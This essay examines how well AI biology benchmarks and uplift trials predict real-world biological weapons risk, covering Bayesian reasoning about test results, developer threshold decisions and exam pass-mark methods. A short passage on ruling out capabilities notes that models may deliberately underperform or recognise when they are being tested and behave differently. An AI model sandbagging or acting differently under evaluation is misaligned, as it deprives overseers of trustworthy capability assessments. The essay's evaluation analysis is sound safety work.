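Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to run a whole protocol in order and on time takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but they think the simplest routes to misuse need only the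 basic skills, so biosecurity specialists are taking a risk if they rely on inexperience to prevent misuse. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and that thousands of students, some still at school, engineer organisms for an annual competition.

Those numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work. However, most of them had a teacher, a working laboratory and classmates who had made the same mistakes, and an attacker working in secret might have none of these. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) describes a case closer to the threat, in which a Norwegian ultranationalist carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. Brent and McKelvey warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may be falsely reassuring. One success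 shows that an attacker can do such work, but not how many try and fail. Chemistry may also be a poor guide to work with living cells.

Active Site's trial partly supports both sides. Its organisers had expected growing cells to be difficult, because people normally learn sterile technique and how to judge cells by eye from a mentor, but 55% of the internet group succeeded. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, so people can apparently learn some of these skills by watching. More than four fifths of each group failed at assembling DNA and producing the virus, and Rodriguez and colleagues have shown that some of those failures were planning mistakes. Still, whatever the causes, about 94% of all participants did not finish the core tasks in eight weeks.

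Anthropic has suggested that a sufficiently advanced model could itself be a source of "otherwise tacit" knowledge. That is plausible for what Jia and colleagues call weak tacit knowledge, which experts could put into words but usually haven't. VCT tests this kind of knowledge, but a written question can cover only what somebody has been able to write down. Jia and colleagues distinguish weak tacit knowledge from somatic knowledge, such as muscle memory, and a model's score on a written test can't show whether its user has the necessary manual skill.

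### Results that age with the models

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that misled Active Site's participants. A repeat of the trial with current models could therefore find greater uplift. Developers launched four frontier models during the trial, and its results were published almost eight months after the first session. By April 2026, SecureBio was testing an early version of GPT-5.5 that exceeded every expert score on SecureBio's question-and-answer benchmarks.

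Evidence that links scores to outcomes therefore becomes more outdated with each release, and a negative result becomes outdated faster than a positive one. If a model gave novices a great deal of help, a more capable successor probably would too, provided its safeguards were no stricter, but nobody can assume that the successor to an unhelpful model will also give little help. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about a repeat held in 2026 or 2030, and the median forecast for the model group was only 7% for 2026 and 11% for 2030. The forecasters had just learned that their first forecasts were too high, and may have overcorrected.

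The closest thing to a trial with 2026 models involved no laboratory work. According to the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs, none of them weapons specialists, 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Nobody produced a complete protocol, but the 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group's protocols were also significantly better than those of a group with only the internet, though that group had just six members.

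Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on VCT, more than twice the experts' average, yet people with doctorates who used it still wrote plans with several critical failures. Working alone, the model averaged 4.0 critical failures over five runs, about the same as the biologists it was helping. This fits what Zhang and colleagues found with novices.

Mythos Preview scored higher on VCT than Opus 4.6, which scored 48.3%, and its users also produced better protocols, as we would expect if scores predict outcomes. But people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than people using Opus 4.6. This reversal may mean nothing, because the Opus 4.5 group had only ten people, and they had four days in which to use their 16 hours, while the later groups had three. With groups this small, the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is also hard to interpret.

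In September 2026, Anthropic reported an exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 in which five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned how to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of specialists in plant disease from those of generalists, and seven of the nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model. These results suggest that the model helped considerably, but no group worked without a model, so the exercise can't show how much it helped. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's chemical and biological testing, urges the company to scale up its evaluations with human participants.

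### Cheap evidence and strong evidence

Sceptics have long said that this field rests on too little data. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, by Peppin and colleagues, reviewed the studies available in late 2024 and judged many of them speculative or weak in method. They thought the literature did not show an immediate risk from the models of the time, and wanted research to consider the whole path to harm instead of access to information alone. Their conclusion about risk concerned models that are now long out of date, but their criticism of method has held up better, since the first large trial found that excellent benchmark scores had translated into little measurable success in the laboratory.

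SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts much of this criticism but defends benchmarks. It ranks evidence in four tiers, from least to most conclusive: theoretical arguments, evaluations run on a computer (including benchmarks), uplift studies in real laboratories, and actual attacks and near misses. The point of the first three is to avoid having to wait for the fourth. SecureBio compares benchmarks to test-tube experiments in drug development, which are less convincing than a clinical trial but quick enough to screen many candidates. It argues that anyone who dismisses benchmarks is demanding a standard of evidence that nobody can meet for every new model.

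SecureBio builds benchmarks, so it has an interest in the argument, but it acknowledges their faults and says that the connection between scores and potential for harm is "poorly understood". It also warns that if a trial's tasks are too hard or its participants too few, people may conclude that there is no risk when the trial could not have detected one. SecureBio considers Active Site's trial the only one so far that is large enough to be informative, and even that one had too few successes to measure a moderate effect.

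Cost is a weaker argument for benchmarks than it appears. SecureBio says developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a good trial costs millions. But METR gives a cost of $1.9 million for Active Site's trial, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. METR says the main constraint is the shortage of people who can run such a trial, since Active Site's took four people more than a year. Benchmarks are far cheaper to rerun on the next model, but METR notes that this matters less if models overtake the experts within months, because the score then no longer provides reassurance.

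SecureBio's most useful proposal is to connect benchmark scores with trial results. Vaccine researchers look for "correlates of protection", such as an antibody level that predicts whether a person will fall ill, so that they don't need a full trial for every new version of a vaccine. SecureBio wants similar "correlates of uplift". Researchers would study where models fail to help people in a trial, find or write benchmark tasks that test for the same failures, and check whether higher scores correlate with more help to users. They could then run those tasks on each new model before its release. The reanalysis of Active Site's transcripts is a start because it identifies specific mistakes to test for.

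Establishing that benchmark scores correlate with what people can do would take more trials than anyone has run. Active Site's trial compared people who had a mixture of high-scoring models with people who had none. It did not compare groups whose models had different scores, so it can't show whether ten more points on VCT would mean more successes in the laboratory. Future trials could give one group an older model and another group a newer one, and METR says that adding a model is straightforward once the participants are in place. Schmon's warning would still apply, and a relationship established with one generation of models might not hold for the next.

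METR proposes running trials about every six months and relying on benchmarks in between. If a trial then finds that a model helps novices much more than expected from its scores, the developer can tighten the safeguards. METR adds that this works only if the risk in the meantime is tolerable and the release is reversible. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, can't recall copies already downloaded.

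## What a low score and a high score can show

No trial has yet shown how much uplift goes with a given benchmark score, so developers have to interpret the scores themselves. A low score usually supports a firmer conclusion than a high one, because many biology benchmarks test knowledge that a model would probably need to give dangerous help but that isn't enough on its own. A model that gets basic questions about growing viruses wrong probably can't guide a novice through the whole process, while a model that gets them right might still be little help. Ho and Berg considered a low score on the benchmarks that companies were using in 2025 a good sign that a model added little risk, and a high score "highly ambiguous".

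A developer rules out a dangerous capability when it concludes from the evidence that a model lacks the capability, and rules it in when it concludes that the model has it. In these tests, a pass is the bad result because it means the model scored above the threshold.

### What ruling out requires

A model's failure at a task rules out a danger only if causing the harm requires that task, the testers got close to the model's best performance, and the model did not deliberately underperform.

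A model may be able to give useful help even if it fails a task that looks basic. Ho and Berg point out that VCT's format, which requires picking out every true statement from a list, is harder for models than ordinary multiple choice or writing out an answer. A model could therefore score badly and still give good advice to someone who described the problem.

Automatic scoring can cause the same problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test of whether the model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening systems of companies that sell synthetic DNA. The model met all five criteria for one pathogen out of ten, far short of the result that Anthropic would consider even a low concern. But this gave Anthropic little reassurance, because the scoring may reject some designs that would work and accept others that wouldn't. Anthropic plans to drop the test.

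OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as High even though the model scored below OpenAI's threshold on ProtocolQA. That decision also makes more sense if a model can be dangerous without reaching the threshold. If a model had to troubleshoot that well to be dangerous, this one fail would have outweighed the three passes. The threshold was the score of a scientist near the top of a group with PhDs, and a model could presumably help a novice without being that good.

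Even when a task is necessary, testers may not bring out everything the model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case from cybersecurity. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Google's Project Zero team then gave the same model better scaffolding, called Naptime, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

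Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, since no method can show that the elicitation was as good as possible. This is logically right, but a developer can make a reasonable decision without proof. For that, it needs to know how likely an attacker is to get much more out of the model than the testers did. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for misuse by people, it would be enough for testers to be better at elicitation than attackers, though they think testing in 2024 fell well short of this.

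Developers have some advantages over attackers. They can train a model specifically for the dangerous task or test a version without safety training. Anthropic used a version without safety training for several tests of Mythos 5.1 because refusals would have lowered the scores, though even that version occasionally refused. These advantages disappear if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

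Developers also have a reason not to try very hard to elicit dangerous capabilities. Ho and Berg note that a company could avoid extra safeguards by testing or reporting too little, and suggest that tests by outsiders may deserve more trust. A team can get the result its employer would prefer without being dishonest, just by stopping after the model has failed a few times.

For a low score to show that a model lacks a capability, the model also has to be trying to do well. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognise when someone is testing them, so they may act differently in tests than in real use.

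Companies sometimes want a low score to be evidence about the next stretch of training as well as the current model. They therefore test for precursor capabilities, which are easier skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart object that the dangerous skills might follow too soon for the easier ones to give any warning, or that a single improvement could produce both at once. Testing each new model before release would catch many such surprises, but only if the tests are good.

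### What ruling in requires

To conclude from a pass that a model is dangerous, a developer has to assume that a model able to do the task could also give an attacker most of the help they need. This is rarely true of benchmark questions. In Active Site's laboratory trial, novices used models that outscored expert virologists, but very few of the novices finished the core tasks.

Whether a model's advice is enough to enable an attack depends on who the attacker is. Ho and Berg cite virologists who say that making a synthetic virus requires a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. A novice at home would lack one however good the advice was. But Ho and Berg add that quite a lot of people already have access to such equipment. Advice might be the main thing these people lack, so the same score is more worrying if the likely attacker already works in a laboratory.

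A high score on a harder test comes closer to being sufficient evidence of a dangerous capability. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics runs one such test for Anthropic. The model gets RNA sequences, each with a measured value, but isn't told what the values represent. It has to predict the values of other sequences and design new ones with values as high as possible. Dyno has given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology, and Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 matches top performers in that market. But Anthropic calls the test a "necessary but insufficient" indicator of the ability to design novel sequences, and a design is only an early step towards a weapon.

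If passing a test were nearly enough to show that a model is dangerous, the test would be so demanding that many dangerous models would fail it, including any that could help only with the step that usually defeats attackers. Failing it would therefore offer little reassurance. For this reason, a single test is seldom good at both identifying dangerous models and ruling out danger.

### A worked example

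Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how large the difference can be. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose that before testing, a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous. The test is on an easy, necessary task. A dangerous model passes 98% of the time, and a harmless one passes 70% of the time. The probability of danger after a pass is

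P(dangerous | pass) = (0.98 × 0.10) / (0.98 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.135

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 models, 1,000 are dangerous. The test is passed by 980 of the dangerous models and 6,300 of the 9,000 harmless ones. Of the 7,280 models that pass, 980 are dangerous, so a pass raises the developer's estimate of the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 13.5%. Of the 2,720 that fail, 20 are dangerous, so a fail lowers the estimate to 0.7%.

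A pass multiplies the odds of danger by 1.4 (0.98 divided by 0.70), while a fail divides them by 15 (0.30 divided by 0.02). More tests of the same kind help only if they are independent. Four independent passes would raise the probability to about 30%. But if all four tests mostly measure general capability, as some biology benchmarks may, the other three passes add almost no evidence to the first.

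If weak elicitation causes a fifth of the dangerous models that would have passed to fail instead, 196 dangerous models move from the passes to the fails. Of the 2,916 models that fail, 216 are then dangerous, so a model that fails has a 7.4% chance of being dangerous, about ten times as high as before. A fail looks the same to the developer whether the elicitation was strong or weak.

This assumes that weak elicitation affects only dangerous models. If it also caused a fifth of the harmless models that would have passed to fail, a model that failed would have a 5.2% chance of being dangerous, still far more than 0.7%.

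Saturation makes a pass weaker evidence, because harmless models pass more often as models in general improve. If they pass 97% of the time, a pass leaves the probability at 10.1%, almost exactly where it began.

### The cost of each mistake

Whether 10.1% or 0.7% is acceptable depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose that restricting a harmless model does 1 unit of harm and missing a real danger does 20. If the probability of danger is p, releasing the model without extra safeguards has an expected harm of 20p. If the safeguards work, adding them has an expected harm of 1 − p, because they are needless only when the model is harmless. The developer should therefore add them when 20p is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is above 1/21, or about 4.8%.

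The table applies this to the tests above and to a hard test that 50% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones pass. These numbers are also illustrative.

| Test | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Easy test, good elicitation | 13.5% | 0.7% |
| Easy test, weak elicitation | 11.1% | 7.4% |
| Saturated test | 10.1% | 6.9% |
| Hard test | 52.6% | 5.5% |

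The developer started with a probability of 10%, so it should add safeguards even if it runs no test. A pass on any test leaves that decision unchanged. In the table, only a fail on the easy test with good elicitation takes the probability below 4.8%. A developer that gets this result can justify releasing the model without the extra safeguards.

If the elicitation was weak, the same failing score doesn't justify the release, because the developer believes the chance of danger is 0.7% when it is 7.4%. With these numbers, the release becomes unjustified once weak elicitation hides the capability of only about 12% of the dangerous models that would otherwise pass the test.

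The decision also depends on the starting probability. A fail on the easy test could justify release at any starting probability up to about 43% with good elicitation, but only up to about 6.5% with weak elicitation. A pass would change a developer's decision from omitting safeguards to adding them only if the starting probability were between about 3.4% and 4.8%. Two people who agree completely about a benchmark can therefore disagree about the decision, because one thinks attacks with this kind of help are plausible and the other thinks physical obstacles would stop nearly all of them.

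The ratio of 20 is as arbitrary as the rest. For a pandemic it could be far too low, and above 135 even the well-elicited fail would not justify release. Needless restrictions also do harm. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. The blocks had been getting in the way of legitimate users, but Anthropic could reverse them, whereas it could not undo an attack that resulted from a missed danger.

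Governments face a similar choice over a longer period. Bengio and colleagues call it an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people unprotected. The example suggests that conclusive data may not be necessary when one mistake is much worse than the other. But people could use that argument to justify almost any restriction if they are free to choose the starting probability and how bad each mistake would be.

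### Two kinds of saturation

A safety test can stop being useful long before the leading models' scores become indistinguishable, because every serious model may already pass the threshold.

Since at least 2025, leading models have easily beaten the expert average of about 22% on VCT. Anthropic described the test as saturated in the system card for Claude Opus 4 because the model had passed that average. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score by any model at the time was 43.8%. They were right that VCT could still measure progress, but with its threshold at the expert average, it had already lost most of its value for ruling out danger.

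VCT has since become less useful for ranking models too. Anthropic recently changed how it runs the test. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 under the old method (59% to 56%) but lower under the new one (55% to 59%). Anthropic doesn't think the differences are meaningful. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on the original VCT as on VCT-v2, an updated version that is harder to answer with shortcuts.

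A developer could raise the threshold to, say, 70%, so that current models would fail again. But their failure would be reassuring only if a model had to score at least 70% to be dangerous, and nobody has shown that. With a threshold that high, VCT might be more like the hard test in the table.

### The Claude Opus 4 decision

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stronger set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic had intended these protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not concluded that Opus 4 could do this. Ho and Berg quote its explanation that the step was "precautionary and provisional", and that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" for Opus 4 in the way it was for every earlier model.

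Anthropic found that it could no longer rule out the danger with Opus 4. In the terms of the example, its earlier models' results had lowered the probability of danger below the level at which safeguards are justified, but Opus 4's results did not. The lack of good evidence that the model was safe was enough to justify safeguards, even without strong evidence that it was dangerous.

Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. The public biology benchmarks had rapidly saturated, and even those about practical laboratory skills left out much of what makes real work difficult. Companies had published few details of their other tests. The tests also did little to answer sceptics who think that equipment and manual skill are the real obstacles. Ho and Berg nevertheless thought Anthropic was "largely justified",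 because the available evidence made the danger plausible.

These two judgements are compatible. If a missed danger is much worse than a needless restriction, a modest probability of danger justifies safeguards, and weak evidence may leave the probability at that level. The argument is weaker in its use of the word "plausible", because Ho and Berg don't put a number on it. Someone who thought the chance of danger was one in a thousand could accept their whole analysis of the tests and still consider the safeguards unnecessary.

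If a company adds safeguards whenever it can't rule out a danger, and its tests for ruling out danger have saturated, every later model of similar or greater ability will need the same safeguards. This is roughly what happened at Anthropic, which was still applying ASL-3 protections in July 2026, when it used them for Claude Opus 5.

### How developers reason now

The lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, now called CB-1, concerns significant help with known weapons for people with a basic technical background. On the automated tests for this level, Mythos 5.1 scored far above the experts on VCT. It also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks where Anthropic considers anything over 0.80 notable. The summary of Anthropic's system card says the company judges the model to have CB-1 capabilities. The detailed text says only that the results support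 the view that the model "may" cross the threshold, and that it's difficult to be fully confident either way. Anthropic treats the model as having crossed the threshold because it is generally more capable than earlier models that Anthropic treated the same way.

The cautious wording fits the results better, but which wording is right hardly matters for this decision, because the safeguards are already in place and no plausible score would lead Anthropic to remove them. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold when the relevant protections already exist. That is a sensible use of testers' time, as long as the protections work.

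The open question for Anthropic is whether a model has reached the higher threshold, CB-2, which means it can replace the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic describes its automated tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for judging this. On the RNA task, Mythos 5.1 beat the lower of Anthropic's two benchmarks, the 75th percentile of the human participants, in both prediction and design. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, based on weaknesses people had noticed while working with it. The model rarely produced new ideas, tended to accept a user's framing of a problem, and made optimistic plans that it revised only when someone challenged them. It also sometimes misrepresented the findings of papers it cited.

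This is still a way of ruling out a dangerous capability, using expert judgement instead of a benchmark score, so it depends on the same assumptions. Anthropic has to assume that a model needs good strategic judgement and original ideas to replace a specialist, which is reasonable for novel weapons. It also has to assume that the testers saw the model at its best, but most of the expert testing used an earlier version without safety training. Anthropic suspects that this version had somewhat worse weaknesses than the final model, and says this modestly reduces its confidence. It also says that better prompts and software partly fix the failures, though the lack of new ideas remains.

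The experts' ratings also varied a good deal. On a scale from 0 to 4, the biologists gave the model a median of 2 for uplift, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0, meaning that it offered nothing beyond a textbook. The tester's skill may therefore matter as much as the model's ability, and an attacker might get as much help as the first two chemists or as little as the third.

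Developers and outside testers also compare each new model with the last one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2. SecureBio likewise found no sudden jump in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological capabilities. The model improved slightly on VCT and on a test about human pathogens, but did worse than earlier models on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge.

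Saturated benchmarks can still help with this kind of comparison, since a sudden change in scores would be a reason to investigate. But a series of small improvements could add up to a dangerous capability without any single model standing out. The comparison also depends on the original judgement about the first model in the series being sound.

Some developers have stopped running tests that no longer help them make decisions. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had beaten the highest human scores on many of them. It now relies more on how the model performs in its staff's daily work and on whether the company's research is speeding up. Anthropic has become less confident in its assessment of this risk, partly because the most concrete tests are saturated. *Section 2*, an earlier summary of part of the Claude Mythos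 Preview system card, says that Anthropic's February 2026 policy puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing the overall risk.

OpenAI has kept its levels and sorted its tests by the decision they inform. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one group of biology tests for the High level, another for Critical, and a third that is only informational. Its cybersecurity tests have Critical and informational groups but none for High, which suggests that OpenAI considers it settled whether the model reaches that level. OpenAI still uses ProtocolQA, but its October tests of the biology model GPT-Rosalind-6 also included newer ones, such as one on predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble.

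The newest tests are designed to be hard to pass by recalling published work. Turner describes Bio-Probe, in which a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. The answers come from 21 experimental results that seven academics obtained in 2025 or 2026 and have not yet shared publicly. Another test, EUREKA-Bench, asks for new methods in computational biology and grades their accuracy and novelty separately. OpenAI reasons that open-ended creativity could lead to threats that are hard to anticipate. EUREKA-Bench therefore tests for something close to the originality that Anthropic's experts found lacking in Mythos 5.1. Both tests are exploratory, and Bio-Probe's 21 results are too few to measure small differences between models.

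Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's account of an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to complete a demanding scientific plan with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, said they could not have finished in time without the model. But no team's report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also mentions significant operational problems that came partly from its own products and tools rather than from the model. These problems are a reason to suspect weak elicitation, because an attacker with better software might have produced a more feasible plan.

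Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each of these system cards, agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably hasn't crossed the threshold but objects to how Anthropic decides, which Mowshowitz summarises as gathering a lot of data "and then we vibe". The numbers rise with each model, and Anthropic judges them still too low without making clear what number would have changed its mind.

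## Where the threshold score comes from

A benchmark can't supply the threshold Mowshowitz was asking for. ProtocolQA's questions and marking rules can establish that GPT-6 Astra got 41% right, but not whether 41% is dangerous. FutureHouse never needed a threshold because it wanted to compare models. OpenAI had to get its 54% threshold from outside the test, as does anyone who borrows a benchmark to make decisions.

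Cizek's *Setting Passing Scores*, a 1996 teaching module, quotes Kane's distinction between a performance standard and a passing score. A performance standard describes in words the lowest level of performance that is good enough for some purpose. A passing score is the point on a test's scale that is supposed to represent that level. OpenAI's performance standard for High in biology is meaningful help to novices, and its passing score on ProtocolQA is the 80th percentile of 19 scientists. To connect the two, somebody has to argue that a model at that percentile gives novices roughly that much help.

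### How exam boards choose a pass mark

Testing organisations have procedures for making this connection. In *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, Zieky and Perie recommend that policymakers first write down which decisions the score will affect and why a cut-off would improve them. Educators then describe what a person at each level can do. After that, a panel, ideally of 10 to 15 judges, chooses a provisional score. Officials can adjust the score before approving it, and should check later whether it is working as they hoped.

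The best-known method for the panel's part is named after William Angoff, who described it in a footnote to a 1971 handbook chapter. ExamDeveloper's *Angoff Method*, a help page for exam software, explains the usual version. The judges picture a borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass, and estimate this person's chance of answering each question correctly. The sum of these chances is the score they expect the candidate to get, and it becomes the pass mark.

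Suppose three driving instructors do this for a theory test with five questions. The numbers are invented.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Meaning of a stop sign | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 2. Right of way at a junction | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3. Stopping distance in rain | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4. Recovering from a skid | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
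| 5. Safe gap on a motorway | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Sum | 3.55 | 3.20 | 2.85 | 3.20 |

The panel's pass mark is 3.2 out of 5, or 64%. Nobody can score 3.2, so a learner needs four correct answers. Judge C alone would have required only three, because C expects a borderline learner to find the questions harder. This doesn't mean that C cares less about road safety.

The pass mark depends on the questions. If the examiners replaced the stop sign question with one that a borderline learner had a 30% chance of getting right, the pass mark would fall to 2.6 but still represent the same standard of driving. If the pass mark were instead fixed at 64%, the harder question would raise the standard needed to pass, even if nobody intended that.

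In 1978 the education researcher Gene Glass wrote that all such standards were either "blatantly arbitrary" or based on arbitrary premises. Popham and others replied that a judgement need not be capricious. Zieky and Perie accept that there are no "true" cut scores that even a perfect panel could find. Cizek therefore defines standard setting as a procedure, similar to due process in law, in which people follow sensible rules and can explain how they reached a number. A good procedure can still produce a bad number, because the judges may all share the same mistake, but it lets outsiders see who the judges were, what they estimated and how far they disagreed.

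Officials may still adjust the panel's number, for example because they think failing a competent candidate is worse than passing an incompetent one. They may also need several numbers for one test. Zieky and Perie give the example of a university that tests foreign applicants' English and may want a higher score for its English department than for mathematics. An AI developer might likewise need one threshold for a model's ability to help beginners and another for its ability to help trained biologists.

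A panel could apply Angoff's method to ProtocolQA. The borderline candidate would be a model that can only just give a novice meaningful help, and the judges would estimate its chance of finding each planted error. But driving instructors have taught many borderline learners, whereas nobody has identified a model at that borderline. Models also have uneven abilities, so one that can explain an obscure reaction might miss an obvious mistake in the next question.

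The contrasting groups method, also on Zieky and Perie's list, relies less on imagination. Testers give the test to people they know to be competent and to people they know aren't, then look for the score that best separates the two groups. For AI, the groups would be models that had helped novices in laboratory trials and models that hadn't, but Active Site's trial didn't compare one model with another.

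### Human experts as the yardstick

AI developers usually compare the model with human experts instead, as OpenAI did on ProtocolQA and Anthropic did on VCT and the RNA design task.

Testing specialists call this a norm-referenced method, because the pass mark depends on how a group of people performed. According to Cizek, it was common in early standard setting, when an exam board might set the pass mark one standard deviation below the group's average. By the 1970s most testers had switched to methods like Angoff's, which start from what a person ought to be able to do. They objected that a candidate can outperform a weak group and still be incompetent.

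Beating the experts means that the model gives more right answers than the experts it was compared with, on questions like these and under the conditions of the test. Ho and Berg thought that beating experts on VCT lent "special credibility" to the claim that models could help amateurs, though they remained wary of inferring uplift from anything resembling multiple choice.

Outscoring the experts doesn't mean that a model can do an expert's job, or that a novice who uses it will perform like an expert. A model that scores below them may still be dangerous, because even a mediocre virologist could give a novice enough help if they were always available and never asked why the novice wanted to know.

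The threshold also depends on who is tested and how their scores are summarized. If OpenAI had used the average of its 19 scientists instead of the 80th percentile, the threshold would presumably have been lower, and Astra might have passed. With so few people, the 80th percentile is uncertain too. If the 19 were a random sample of similar scientists, a 95% confidence interval for the true 80th percentile would run from the eighth-highest score to the highest, so one or two different volunteers could have moved the threshold noticeably. Testing more scientists would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be an estimate of how well scientists do.

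### Five times a baseline of 25%

In 2025, Anthropic based the threshold for one of its tests on uplift, which is closer to what its policy is about. The test was a text-based trial of how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic said that a fivefold total uplift would indicate "significant additional risk". It measured uplift against people who had only the internet, who scored 25%.

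Ho and Berg noted that a fivefold uplift from 25% would require a score of 125%. If the scale stopped at 100%, the largest possible uplift was fourfold and no model could have reached the threshold. They acknowledge that the scale might have gone higher, but Anthropic had not published the scale's range or the marking scheme.

Anthropic also gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8. Ho and Berg's best guess was that this meant the difference between the two groups' scores divided by the score of the group with the model. That would fit a fivefold increase, since (5 − 1) / 5 = 0.8. They thought subtracting one score from the other would be more natural. By that definition, though, an uplift of 0.8 over a baseline of 25% would require a score of 105%, which is also impossible on an ordinary percentage scale.

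A multiplier is an awkward threshold even when it gives a score of 100% or less, because that score depends on the baseline. Five times a baseline of 5% is 25%, so most people with the model would still fail, while five times a baseline of 20% is 100%. Anthropic would need to explain why these results were equally worrying, or say that the threshold applied only to the baseline in question.

It matters more why Anthropic chose five instead of three or ten. Anthropic wrote in its system card that it was unsure how uplift in a test translated into the real world, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. The number may therefore have come from a serious calculation, but outsiders can't tell which assumptions that calculation depends on without seeing it.

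### SaferAI's pilot

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has published calculations of this kind for cyberattacks. In March 2025 it reported a pilot in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). SaferAI's experts started from a benchmark result and estimated how likely an attack would be to succeed, whereas Angoff's judges start from a standard and estimate the score that goes with it.

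The scenario was a criminal group attacking a large American company. The model of the attack had six steps:

1. the number of groups that would try
2. the number of attempts each would make in a year
3. the chance of getting into the company's systems through targeted phishing
4. the chance of developing and deploying malware
5. the chance of then achieving their aims, such as stealing data
6. the damage from a successful attack

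The pilot covered only the malware step. In a separate study, professional forecasters had estimated that a group had a 25% chance of completing this step without AI. The experts had to estimate how that chance would change if the criminals had full access to a language model.

The experts based their estimates on five Cybench tasks, ranked by how long the fastest human team had taken: 7, 42, 123, 244 and 330 minutes. For each task, they assumed it was the hardest the language model could solve and estimated the criminals' chance of success. They had 15 minutes per task to read about it, make an estimate, discuss it and revise it.

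Of the twenty people invited, eleven accepted and seven finished the two-hour online workshop. Murray and colleagues excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question. The experts estimated that the language models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. For a model that could solve all of Cybench, they estimated a 40% to 65% chance. However, four other tasks in the benchmark had taken human teams longer than the hardest one the experts considered.

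The experts worked in two groups, which reached different conclusions. The published answers give these averages for the three easiest tasks, after discussion:

| Fastest human time on the hardest task solved | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28.3% | 27.0% |
| 42 minutes | 41.5% | 27.7% |
| 123 minutes | 39.0% | 30.0% |

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought Cybench tasks were tidy, isolated puzzles, while real malware development involves many connected problems. They also thought few criminals would know how to use a model well. In Kane's terms, the groups disagreed about extrapolation. Both groups had the same information about the model's test performance, so a more precise score wouldn't have settled the argument.

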